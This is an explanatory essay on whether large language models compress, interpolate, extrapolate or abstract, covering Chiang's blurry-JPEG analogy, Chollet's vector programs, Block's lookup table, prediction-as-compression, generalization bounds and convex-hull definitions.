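# What Large Language Models Learn: Compression, Interpolation, Extrapolation and Abstraction

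## What the four accounts claim

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Repeating this can produce an essay, a translation or a page of working code. Engineers make the model by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. They don't write the rules the finished model follows, so people can disagree about what it has learned.

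Some people describe a trained language model as a compressed copy of its training text (compression). Others say that it fills in between examples it has seen (interpolation), reaches beyond them (extrapolation), or has learned general rules (abstraction). Arguments about these accounts tend to go wrong early because the four address different questions. Compression is a claim about how much of the text the model retains. Interpolation and extrapolation are claims about where the model succeeds, relative to its training text, and abstraction is a claim about how it gets its answers.

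### Training and use

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments with no meaning of their own. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4, whose software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". For the older GPT-3, "940" is a single token, while "941" is split into "9" and "41", a difference that matters below.

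The numbers inside the model are its parameters, or weights. They start at random values, so the first predictions are no better than chance. After each round of predictions an algorithm nudges the weights in the direction that would have given the true next tokens a higher probability. Log-loss measures the error: if the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the log-loss on that token is −log₂ p, in bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/1024 costs 10. A model that gives every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability pays about 15.6 bits each time. Over a text of N tokens, training drives down the average:

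L = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Bits are the natural unit here because good prediction provably amounts to good lossless compression.

This first and largest stage, called pretraining, can use trillions of words. It produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train the model further on sample prompts with good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, people or software score the model's own attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

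A language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. But if a prompt gives it a few English sentences with their French translations, then a new English sentence, it will usually respond with a French sentence. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is hard to explain with any account that treats the model as only a store, because the new sentence and its translation may never have been in the store.

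### The compression account

The best-known version is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). It starts with a photocopier fault. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house. The original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. Modern copiers scan a page, compress the image and print the result. This one used a format that stores one patch from a group of similar ones and reuses it in place of the others. Such compression is lossy, meaning that it restores the original only approximately, whereas lossless compression restores it exactly. The fault was dangerous because the wrong numbers were legible.

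Chiang then asks the reader to imagine losing the internet forever and having a private server with only one per cent of the space needed to store a copy. Lossless compression can't make the text small enough, so you write a program that finds statistical regularities in the text and stores those, at a ratio of a hundred to one. You can no longer search for an exact quotation, but you can ask questions through an interface that returns the gist. Chiang says ChatGPT is roughly this, and that its hallucinations (fluent, false answers) are compression artifacts like the room labels. He reasons that a good deal of any reconstruction will be invented if ninety-nine per cent of the original is gone.

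Chiang's hundred-to-one ratio is part of a thought experiment, not a measurement of any model. Lost information alone would not explain fluent errors, since a blurred photograph looks blurred. Chiang therefore adds interpolation, which means estimating what is missing from what lies on either side of the gap. An image program interpolates when it fills in a lost pixel with the average of its neighbours. Similarly, when ChatGPT is asked to describe a sock lost in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it produces text that lies between two kinds of writing. The most popular form of the compression account thus already includes the interpolation account.

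He also argues that such a system impresses people because it has to rephrase what it stored, and we read rephrasing as a sign of understanding, as it often is in students. If it stored text losslessly, it would answer with verbatim quotations, and we would take it for a search engine. This is a fair warning, since paraphrase alone cannot show whether a system understands a subject or only holds a blurred copy of the text.

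Three of the essay's claims are open to checking.

1. Exact quotations cannot be recovered. Chiang puts this without exceptions: the words are not what the system stores, so no query returns an exact match. As a universal claim it is false, because models do memorize some training passages verbatim, as Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Lossy compression survives the correction, since a lossy format can still reproduce parts of a file perfectly. The open matter is how much comes back, and which passages.
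2. GPT-3 had not derived the rules of arithmetic. It almost always added or subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but with five digits it was right only ten per cent of the time. Few web pages contain "245 + 821", so Chiang grants that the correct answers were not simple recall. But the wrong ones suggested to him that the model did not carry the 1, although the web is full of explanations of carrying.
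3. The analogy fails once models produce output as good as their input. Saving a JPEG again and again makes it worse. Chiang predicted that OpenAI would do its best to keep machine-written text out of GPT-4's training data, and proposed a company's willingness to train on such text as a measure of its quality. If output ever matched input, he wrote, the comparison with lossy compression would no longer apply.

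The arithmetic claim is the most interesting of these and the least secure. The result concerns one old model, GPT-3, from 2020. Tokenization may also explain the errors. If "940" is one token and "941" is two, the digits do not line up in columns, and Millière and Buckner think this explains much of models' difficulty with long sums. The error Chiang describes also does not look much like blur. Someone who adds 57 and 68 column by column and forgets to carry gets 115 instead of 125, and will make the same mistake in other sums that need a carry. If GPT-3's mistakes had that form, they would be evidence that it had learned part of the rule for addition.

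The output claim is too imprecise to test, because Chiang's essay does not distinguish between training on everything a model writes and training only on answers that passed a check. Success with checked answers would be partly due to the checker.

### The interpolation account

Unlike Chiang, who pictures a language model as stored text, the AI researcher François Chollet pictures it as stored programs. His October 2023 post *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* begins with word2vec, a small Google model from 2013. Word2vec assigned each word a vector, a list of numbers that places the word as a point in space, and training moved words that often occur together closer to one another. The resulting space supported a kind of arithmetic that nobody had trained the model to do. Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point near "queen". One fixed shift turned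 male nouns into female ones, and another turned singulars into plurals.

Chollet thinks large language models do the same on a far greater scale. Each layer of the network builds new vectors as weighted mixtures of the vectors in the layer below, giving more weight to those that are already close. The resulting space is continuous, so a small move changes the meaning a little, and interpolative, so the midpoint between two points has roughly an intermediate meaning. Instead of simple shifts, the model holds millions of complicated functions from the space to itself, which Chollet calls vector programs. "Rewrite this in the style of" is the key that selects a program, while "Shakespeare" and your poem are its inputs. A differently worded request leads to a neighbouring point and a slightly different program.

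Because the store is continuous, it can return more than was put into it, including points between the data. Some of these points are useful and true. Others correspond to nothing, and Chollet explains hallucination by these. Chiang instead blames detail that the model has lost. Both explanations fit the same observed behaviour, so hallucinations are poor evidence for choosing between them.

In that post Chollet offered the program store as one mental model among several. He was blunter in February 2024, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. He said that language models are "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" and work by memorization and interpolation, which is enough for known tasks that match the training data but stops working when a system must adapt to something new. This claim is testable, unlike the mental model, and Chollet qualified it in December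 2024, after OpenAI's o3 model did well on his puzzle test.

His argument from prompts is weaker than it looks. He reasons that if models understood a request, it would not matter whether you wrote "rewrite" or "rephrase". But people's reasoning also shifts with irrelevant features of a problem. Studies from the 1980s found that people accept an invalid syllogism more readily when its conclusion is believable. Millière and Buckner cite this finding to caution against drawing quick conclusions from such lapses in models. Sensitivity to wording shows that something other than a clean rule affects a model's answers, but the model may still have learned a rule.

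### Definitions that a test can use

Millière and Buckner follow statistical learning in defining interpolation and extrapolation by how well the training data cover an input or task. Interpolation is prediction for inputs or tasks that are sufficiently similar to training examples, under an appropriate notion of similarity. Extrapolation is prediction where the training data give little or no support. A stricter geometric definition counts a prediction as interpolation only if the new point falls inside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. A careful sceptic who accepts the coverage definition grants that models produce new text, but says that they succeed where coverage is good and become unreliable where it is poor.

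Whether a success counts as interpolation depends on which measure of similarity is "appropriate". Adding two twenty-digit numbers is very different from adding two three-digit numbers if you compare lengths, but very similar if you compare the operation at each column. Someone who chooses the measure after seeing the result can call any success interpolation, which makes the claim empty. Testing the claim therefore requires choosing the measure in advance and having some way to find out what the training data contained, which outsiders cannot do for most commercial models.

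The most useful starting point for abstraction is a distinction that Millière and Buckner borrow from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, between computations that are specific to their content and computations that run the same way whatever they are about. A model may have learned to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", a disposition that is useful for nothing else. Inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" is an example of the second kind, because it works the same way whether P concerns cats or interest rates. A workable definition is therefore that a model has learned an abstraction to the extent that a single internal procedure gives its answers across cases that differ on the surface. The definition allows for degrees because people, who surely have abstractions, also mix rules with association.

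Arithmetic shows how the definitions differ. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. Suppose a model has trained on the sums of half of them. Adding the other half correctly is interpolation, whatever method the model uses. Adding twenty-digit numbers correctly is extrapolation. Using one procedure to carry the 1, whatever the digits are, is abstraction. A model could do that and still fail at twenty digits because its network has too few steps to finish the sum. A model can also extrapolate without abstraction. For example, a straight line fitted to a few points predicts distant ones correctly if the true relation happens to be straight.

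### The lookup table, and a bad argument

All of this supposes that the model does more than look up answers. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a system that does nothing else. Block considers every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, a vast but finite number. A large and clever team keeps those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A judge then types sentence A. The machine finds all the remaining strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

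The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, so good answers alone cannot establish whether a system is intelligent. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences (a figure he calls utterly arbitrary) and an hour's talk takes a hundred of them, the table needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block does not accept the table's size as an objection, because a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible.

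For real models the count matters, because no set of weights can hold such a table. Language models also demonstrably write text that was not in their training data. Millière and Buckner therefore conclude that they are not literally Block's machine. But language models could still work partly as lookup tables. Neural networks can learn randomly assigned labels for millions of items, where there is no rule to find, and a model may answer a test question from memory if the question was in its training data. In 2024 Millière and Buckner proposed treating the lookup table as a null hypothesis to be rejected case by case, which seems the right use for it.

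Developers train these models to predict the next token, but it does not follow that the models only predict tokens and so cannot reason or hold general rules. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. A piano is a set of hammers that strike strings, yet it can produce harmony. The goal that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does, and later training also rewards things other than prediction.

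The same objection applies to the claims "it only compresses" and "it only interpolates" when their only support is the training objective. This objection removes one argument against abstraction in language models, but it isn't evidence that they abstract. Some arguments from design also survive it, since mathematicians can prove that networks of a given type and size cannot perform certain computations. Without such a proof, someone has to examine the trained model.

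### Which accounts can be true together

Chiang gives the best reason not to treat compression and abstraction as competing accounts. Any compression program will somewhat shrink a file of a million worked arithmetic examples, but Chiang writes that the way to shrink it most is probably to derive the principles of arithmetic and write the code for a calculator. The calculator would also handle sums that were never in the file. Similarly, a program that contains the law that force equals mass times acceleration can drop many words from a physics article and restore them later. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, has offered a cash prize since 2006 for lossless compression of one gigabyte of Wikipedia, partly because he expects the best compression to come from understanding the text. The zip format reduces the file to about 300 megabytes, and the record when Chiang wrote was 115 megabytes.

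A calculator program lets the compressor leave the answers out of the file, but not the questions. If the questions were picked at random, no rule can regenerate them, and the compressor has to store them one by one. Ordinary text also mixes material that follows rules, such as grammar and physics, with material that mostly does not, such as birthdays and telephone numbers. A good compressor of the web should therefore hold both rules and memorized particulars, so finding one in a model is not evidence that the other is missing. Chiang does not dispute that compression can lead to rules, but he claims that GPT-3, judging by its arithmetic, had not reached that point.

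Compression and interpolation are also compatible. The Decoder's *Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program* reports Chollet's claim that models acquire their vector programs as a by-product of compressing language. By definition, a model cannot both interpolate and extrapolate in a single case, but it can interpolate in translation and extrapolate in arithmetic. The accounts conflict when one of them is taken to rule out the others. If models only memorize and interpolate, they must fail on cases their training data doesn't cover. Anyone who holds that models extrapolate or have learned general rules must expect them to succeed on at least some of those cases.

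Chiang and Chollet state some of the predictions below themselves; the rest follow from the definitions.

| Account | During training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table (null hypothesis) | Log-loss falls on the training text and not on unseen text; storage grows with every new example | Exact answers to stored inputs, nothing useful for the rest |
| Compression | Log-loss falls on unseen text too; once the text outgrows the weights, rare details go first and common patterns stay | The gist is right while exact wording and obscure facts come out garbled; output is worse than the training text |
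| Interpolation | Accuracy on a task rises as similar examples accumulate | Accuracy falls with distance from the training data; small changes of wording alter the answer |
| Extrapolation | Accuracy rises on forms or lengths that the training data lack | Accuracy holds up on cases with little or no similar training data |
| Abstraction | One procedure replaces many stored cases, perhaps suddenly, as in grokking (a jump in test accuracy long after the model has fitted its training examples) | Changes of name, number or topic make little difference; the same internal steps serve all of them |

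## Prediction as compression

Any program that predicts text can be used to compress text without loss, and better predictions produce smaller files. Any compression program can also be used to predict text. This equivalence is a theorem, so it applies to every language model, whatever the model has learned.

### From probabilities to bits

Suppose a weather station reports sun on half of all days, cloud on a quarter, rain on an eighth and snow on an eighth, in random order. Two bits are enough to tell four reports apart. A better code gives sun the single digit 0 and the others 10, 110 and 111, which comes to 1.75 bits a day on average. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that no lossless code can beat a limit called the entropy of the source:

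H = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

Here the entropy is exactly 1.75 bits. A code reaches the limit when it uses log₂(1/p(x)) bits for each message x, but this value is rarely a whole number. A token with a probability of 0.9 should take 0.15 bits, but no codeword is shorter than one bit.

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids the problem by turning the whole text into one number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to how directly the method applies to language models. Suppose the text is "the cat sat" and a model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 as the first token. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part for "the", from 0 to 0.6. It then divides that part among the possible second tokens. If "dog" gets the first 30%, "cat"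 the next 50% and all other tokens the rest, the interval for "cat" runs from 0.18 to 0.48. The third token, "sat", narrows the interval again in the same way.

| Token | Probability | Interval kept | Log-loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.74 |
| cat | 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.48 | 1.00 |
| sat | 0.7 | 0.18 to 0.39 | 0.51 |

The encoder now looks for the shortest string of binary digits that pins down a number inside the last interval. The digits 010 stand for all numbers from 0.25 up to 0.375, which lie between 0.18 and 0.39, so three bits are enough. The decoder runs the same model and gets the same intervals. A number that begins 010 is below 0.6, so the first token is "the". It lies between 0.18 and 0.48, so the second is "cat", and the third follows in the same way. (The decoder also needs to know where the text ends, which I leave out here.)

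The last interval is 0.21 wide, the product of the three probabilities, and log₂(1/0.21) is 2.25 bits, the sum of the three log-losses. Rounding to whole bits adds less than two bits to the code, however long the text is. If the text had ended with "ran", which had a probability of 0.3, the interval would have been only 0.09 wide and the code would have needed five bits. A model's total log-loss on a text is therefore the size of the compressed file in bits, and the average is the size in bits per token, so training that lowers the log-loss also makes the file smaller.

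Log-loss on new text cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect model could not predict every choice a writer makes. The lowest achievable loss is the entropy of language, and its exact value is unknown. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports results in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one English letter. On Wikipedia text, the compression program gzip needs 2.58 and a language model trained on modest hardware needs 0.85. On a harder mixture of texts, two far larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, need 0.55 and 0.54.

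You can get predictions from a compressor by adding each possible next letter to a file in turn and measuring how much the compressed version grows. A letter that adds two bits has a probability of about 2⁻², and one that adds nine bits has a probability of about 2⁻⁹. When Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to continue 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords, it produced strings of jumbled letters. Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, continued the same passage with fluent sentences about life peers, although the theorem applies equally to both programs.

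### Three things called compression

When people say that a language model compresses text, they may mean any of three things.

1. Sender and receiver both have the model, and the sender transmits a text as a short code. The model need not have trained on that text, and only the code counts towards the size.
2. The weights serve as an archive of the training text. Their size now counts, and what matters is how much of the text someone could restore from them.
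3. While a model reads a passage, the vectors it computes keep some detail of the passage and drop the rest. This happens afresh with every input.

Chiang's blurry JPEG comparison treats a model's weights as an archive. The most striking measurements, however, are of data sent between two parties who share a model. Delétang and colleagues cut a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech into pieces of 2,048 bytes. They rewrote the bytes as text characters and coded them using the predictions of Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. According to the paper's abstract, the images shrank to 43.4 per cent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 per cent. The image format PNG reached 58.5 per cent, and the audio format FLAC reached 30.3 per cent. The paper's results table has weaker figures for Chinchilla, 48.0 and 21.0 per cent, but they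 still beat both formats.

Chinchilla had trained on web pages, books and code. Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely that some websites contained images or sound written out as text, though they cannot rule it out, so the weights were probably not an archive of these files. The researchers attribute the compression to in-context learning, in which the model picks up the statistics of a piece from its first bytes and then predicts the rest better. Random bytes did not shrink, as expected. A much smaller model, with 3.2 million parameters and trained only on Wikipedia, compressed other Wikipedia text to 17.0 per cent of its size but expanded the images to more than twice their original size. The two models differ in both size and breadth of training text, so either could explain Chinchilla's flexibility.

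### Counting the weights

Meta's Llama 2 7B compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 89 megabytes, or 8.9 per cent of its original size. But the receiver also needs the model to decode the file, and the model's seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Together, the file and the model are 1,408.9 per cent of the original size. If the compression rate held for longer texts, the two together would be smaller than the original for texts above about 15 gigabytes, and smaller than gzip's output above about 60.

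A model's own training text is far longer than that. DeepSeek V3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or around 60 terabytes at four bytes a token. Its 671 billion weights take up 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each. If the model compresses its training text to the 0.55 bits per byte quoted above, the compressed text takes up about 4.1 terabytes, and the weights and compressed text together come to 9 per cent of the original. This is respectable for a lossless archive, but three quarters of it is the compressed text, which nobody distributes with the model. The weights alone cannot restore the training text, and separate measurements are needed to find out how much of it they hold.

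This method counts the full two bytes for every weight, however little information the weight carries. Prequential coding avoids this by not sending the weights at all. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the network's poor predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on it in exactly the same way. The sender encodes the next batch with slightly better predictions, and the process repeats. By the end, the receiver has both the whole text and the trained network. The total code length is the sum of the log-losses during training, plus the length of a short training script.

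Suppose a training run over a billion tokens averages 4 bits per token and ends at 3. The compressed file is then 4 billion bits long, 1 billion more than if the model had predicted at its final rate from the start. A larger network makes the file longer only if it learns more slowly. Delétang and colleagues note that this method compresses better when a network has a great many weights, but they did not use it because both the sender and the receiver would have to train the model. Whether a given model compresses a given text therefore depends on how the model is counted in the compressed size.

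### The shortest program

Charging for the model as well as the code follows an older principle, minimum description length. It recommends the hypothesis H that gives the smallest total for the data x:

L(H) + log₂(1/P(x | H))

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data using that hypothesis. A more complicated hypothesis is worth using only if it shortens the encoding of the data by more bits than it adds to L(H).

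Chiang's example of a file of worked arithmetic illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the file holds a million sums of two random five-digit numbers. Each answer can take about 180,000 values, so storing it takes about 17 bits, and storing all the answers takes about 17 million. A program that adds might be 1,000 bits long. Once the file includes the program, the answers take up almost no space, but the random questions still need about 33 bits each, so the whole file shrinks by only a third. The program starts to save space after about 60 sums. With only 20, storing the answers would take less space. Even an ideal compressor should therefore memorize answers until there are enough examples for a rule to take less space.

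The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. The first million digits of π look random but have low complexity, because a short program can compute them. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No algorithm can compute K(x) in general, but the length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on it.

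In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a theory of prediction built on the same idea. His predictor averages the predictions of all possible programs and gives a program q of ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^−ℓ(q):

S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) · q(x)

Every program contributes to the sum, so S(x) is at least 2^−ℓ(q) · q(x) for whichever q you choose. Taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/S(x)) ≤ log₂(1/q(x)) + ℓ(q)

Solomonoff's predictor therefore needs at most ℓ(q) more bits than the program q to encode a text of any length. For the sums, it would need at most 1,000 more bits than the adding program, however many sums follow.

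This is the best theoretical argument that pushing a system to compress data also pushes it to find rules. But Solomonoff's predictor, like K(x), is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. The theorem shows that a perfect compressor would arrive at the adding program, but it doesn't show that training a network will, since training adjusts one set of weights step by step.

### What a small file guarantees

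Short descriptions also support a guarantee about text that the model has not seen. Only so many files of a given small size exist. If a model fits in a small file and predicts a large number of documents well, luck is an unlikely explanation. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into numbers. Their starting point is a standard result that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

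expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ · √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

Here m is the number of training documents, and Δ is the difference between the best and worst possible loss. P(h) is the weight given to the model h in advance. The guarantee uses Solomonoff's weighting, which gives a model with a file of n bits a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. The guarantee gets tighter as the file shrinks or the number of documents grows.

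Log-loss has no upper limit, which would make Δ infinite, so they mixed a little uniform guessing into every prediction. To keep the file small, they trained only a short list of numbers and used a fixed, randomly chosen rule to turn the list into changes across the network. For a 124-million-parameter model built like OpenAI's GPT-2 and trained on web text, this guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The same network trained in the ordinary way does much better on unseen documents, at 4.35 bits, but its file is so large that the guarantee is 70.76 bits, which is useless because it is worse than uniform guessing.

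Both results rule out a pure lookup table, which would not lower log-loss on unseen text. For the ordinary network, the measured 4.35 bits is enough to show this without the theorem. The result for the compressed network also proves that some of the regularities fit into a small file. Some of these regularities concern word order, since the guarantees were weaker when the researchers shuffled the tokens in each sequence.

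Lotfi and colleagues found that their guarantees improved with model size, and they take this to disprove the claim that larger models are simply better at regurgitating their training data. I think this conclusion is too strong. The guarantees for four larger models, of 354 to 849 million parameters, were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits and did not improve steadily with size. The compressed models also often write ungrammatical text, so a proof about them does not carry over to the models people use. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) applies the method to single tokens instead of whole documents, which gives it many more data points. But any such guarantee covers only new text from the same source as the training text.

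### Separating structure from randomness

The length of a code reflects both what a model has learned about a kind of text and the arbitrary choices in one particular text. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow uses this distinction to object to Chiang's analogy in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A JPEG is meant to recreate one picture, but Fortnow argues that ChatGPT doesn't need to recreate a Wikipedia article, since many other articles would explain the topic as well or better. He treats the existing article as a random draw from the set of good ones. In his analogy, training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice to make frozen concentrate, and the model adds randomness back when it generates text.

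He puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). The aim is to find the shortest program p that describes a set of m texts that includes x, such that the length of p plus log₂ m is close to K(x). If 2¹⁰⁰⁰ articles would serve equally well, it takes 1,000 bits to specify the one somebody wrote, and a model doesn't need those bits.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that a chatbot's answer usually has no single correct wording, unlike an image, where a lossy copy departs from a true original. When they had a model restate its answers briefly before compressing them, the files came to about 3 per cent of the original size.

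Fortnow's account suits wording better than facts. An article with the wrong date of birth does not belong to the set of good articles. If a model has kept the form of a biography but lost the date, adding randomness back produces a plausible but false date, as Chiang would expect. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the post, arguing that the "original picture" in Chiang's analogy is the knowledge in the text, not its exact bytes.

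Fortnow adds that no algorithm can find the ideal p, and that a usable program must also run fast. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the second condition into a definition. Among all programs that can predict the data X within a time limit T, take the program P that makes this total smallest:

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

The length |P| of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computing time can extract. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what that learner still cannot predict. Coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, while the string 010101… has little of either.

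The time limit matters most for data that only look random. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that might stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million bits. With unlimited time you could try every key, so by the classical measures the output contains little more than 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a learner with realistic computing time, the output has nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no structure. The proof assumes, as cryptographers generally do, that secure generators exist.

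The rules of Conway's Game of Life, which switch the cells of a grid on and off, take only a few lines to write. But a learner without enough compute to simulate every step predicts better if it learns which shapes emerge and how they move. It can therefore contain more structure than the program that generated its data. This undercuts one common argument for the compression account, that a model trained to match its data can contain nothing beyond the process that produced the data.

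In practice, the researchers estimate epiplexity from a network's training curve. Their simpler method adds up how far the log-loss exceeds its final value over the course of training, which gives the 1 billion bits in the example of prequential coding. They report that the measure tracks how well models do on data unlike their training data, but they warn that it doesn't show whether the structure it counts is useful for a given task. It also doesn't separate rules from memorized text. If a poem occurs a thousand times in the data, the winning program should contain the poem, so its words count as structure.

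### Detail lost inside the model

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, argue that pretraining is itself lossy compression. Their measurements concern the vectors inside a model, and they rely on a theory called the information bottleneck. Let X be the text so far, Y the text that follows and Z the vector that the network computes from X. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that knowing Z saves in describing X. An ideal summary makes the following quantity as small as possible, where β sets how much prediction is worth:

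I(X;Z) − β · I(Y;Z)

An ideal summary of the input keeps a detail only if it helps to predict what comes next. In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky predicted that networks would approach this ideal in two phases, first gaining information about the output and then discarding irrelevant information about the input.

Conklin and colleagues found both phases in OLMo2 7B, a model whose developers published copies from many points in its training. Information about the following text rose first. Then, as the log-loss levelled off, information about the input fell. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the ideal.

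The researchers also compared 47 finished models on six benchmarks. They measured how economical each model's vectors were by dividing I(Y;Z) by I(X;Z). This ratio correlated with the average score at r = 0.52, which leaves most of the differences between models unexplained, and it did not predict how well models follow instructions. The researchers found a higher correlation, r = 0.76, when they measured how strongly the vectors distinguish answers people preferred from answers they rejected.

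Researchers disputed the theory before anyone applied it to language models. As Conklin and colleagues report, Saxe, Bansal and others showed in 2019 that the second phase can depend on the type of function a network's units compute. The same year, Goldfeld and others found that networks can generalize without this phase.

In the new study, computing the ideal curve for a large vocabulary was intractable, so the researchers assumed a straight line on which I(X;Z) equals I(Y;Z). They acknowledge that the true limit may be stricter. Their estimates use the direction of each vector but ignore its length, and cover at most four tokens of context at a time, in passages of up to 512 tokens. The researchers claim to have a consistent way of comparing models, but not to have measured the true amounts of information. Their statement that models learn an "optimal" compression therefore means that the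 estimates come close to an assumed line.

These measurements also don't establish that training compresses the training text, because a model could drop most of the detail in each passage it reads and still be able to recite a book from its training data.

### What a low log-loss leaves open

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured how many bits per character 31 models needed to encode recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, chosen to postdate the models' training. The fewer bits a model needed, the higher its average score on 12 benchmarks, with a correlation of about −0.95. The researchers left out the size of the weights, so bits per character is log-loss in another unit. Models that predict new text better therefore also do better on tests, a finding consistent with all four accounts.

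A low log-loss also doesn't show whether a model stored information in its weights or took it from the context. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models on the same quantity of long books but varied how much preceding text the models could see. When the models had to answer questions without any source text, scores were highest for those trained with around 2,048 tokens of context and declined for longer contexts. The researchers attribute the decline to training putting less pressure on a model to store a fact in its weights when the surrounding text supplies it. They also prove that the minimum information the weights need for a given level of error never increases as the context grows.

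Average loss also hides rare failures. If a five-digit sum appears once in 10,000 tokens, a model that has learned nothing about addition loses 17 bits on it, which adds only 0.0017 bits per token to the average. A difference that small is easy to miss, even though the missing rule may be what the dispute is about.

Log-loss does not identify the method a model uses, even on a file that contains only sums. Suppose a model's log-loss averages 10 bits per answer on the sums it trained on. It may have memorized two fifths of the answers and be guessing the rest, or it may get the leading digits of every answer right and guess the last three. Testing on new sums would distinguish these cases, because log-loss would rise to 17 bits per answer in the first and stay at 10 in the second. But in the second case, the model might have learned to round the numbers and add them, or it might be averaging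 the answers to similar sums from its training data. If both methods predict the leading digits equally well, they produce the same log-loss on new sums of the same kind.

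## What interpolation and extrapolation mean for a language model

A model that answers a new sum by averaging the answers to similar sums interpolates in the everyday sense of the word. But machine-learning researchers use "interpolation" in at least three ways:

- A prediction is interpolation if the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs.
- A model interpolates if it fits every one of its training examples exactly.
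- A prediction is interpolation if the training data include plenty of examples similar to the new input.

Suppose a model learns to predict children's heights from data on ages two to four and fourteen to sixteen. Nine lies between two and sixteen, so a nine-year-old is inside the convex hull of the data, but no child in the data is close to nine. The model's curve may pass through every recorded height and still be badly wrong about nine-year-olds.

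An older meaning of "extrapolation" adds to the confusion. In the 1940s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the word to mean predicting the next value in a series from earlier ones, such as a gunner predicting the path of a missile. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (Cao, 2025) applies the term to chatbots. In Wiener's sense, a language model extrapolates with every token, even when it reproduces a passage from its training data, so this usage can't help us determine what the model has learned.

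### Inside the convex hull

With one feature, the hull is the range from the smallest value to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. With more features, a new point is more likely to fall outside the hull. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives the example of a medical model trained on patients aged 25 to 60. If the Hispanic patients among them are all between 30 and 40, a Hispanic patient of 50 lies outside the hull, although neither the age nor the ethnicity is unusual by itself. With hundreds of features, almost every new patient lies outside the hull because they are extreme in some combination of features.

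Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than 100 dimensions a new input practically never falls inside the hull. They rely on a 1988 theorem about N points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. In their version, as d grows:

P(new point is inside the hull) → 1 if N > 2^(d/2) / d

P(new point is inside the hull) → 0 if N < 2^(d/2) / d

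In 100 dimensions the boundary is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion points.

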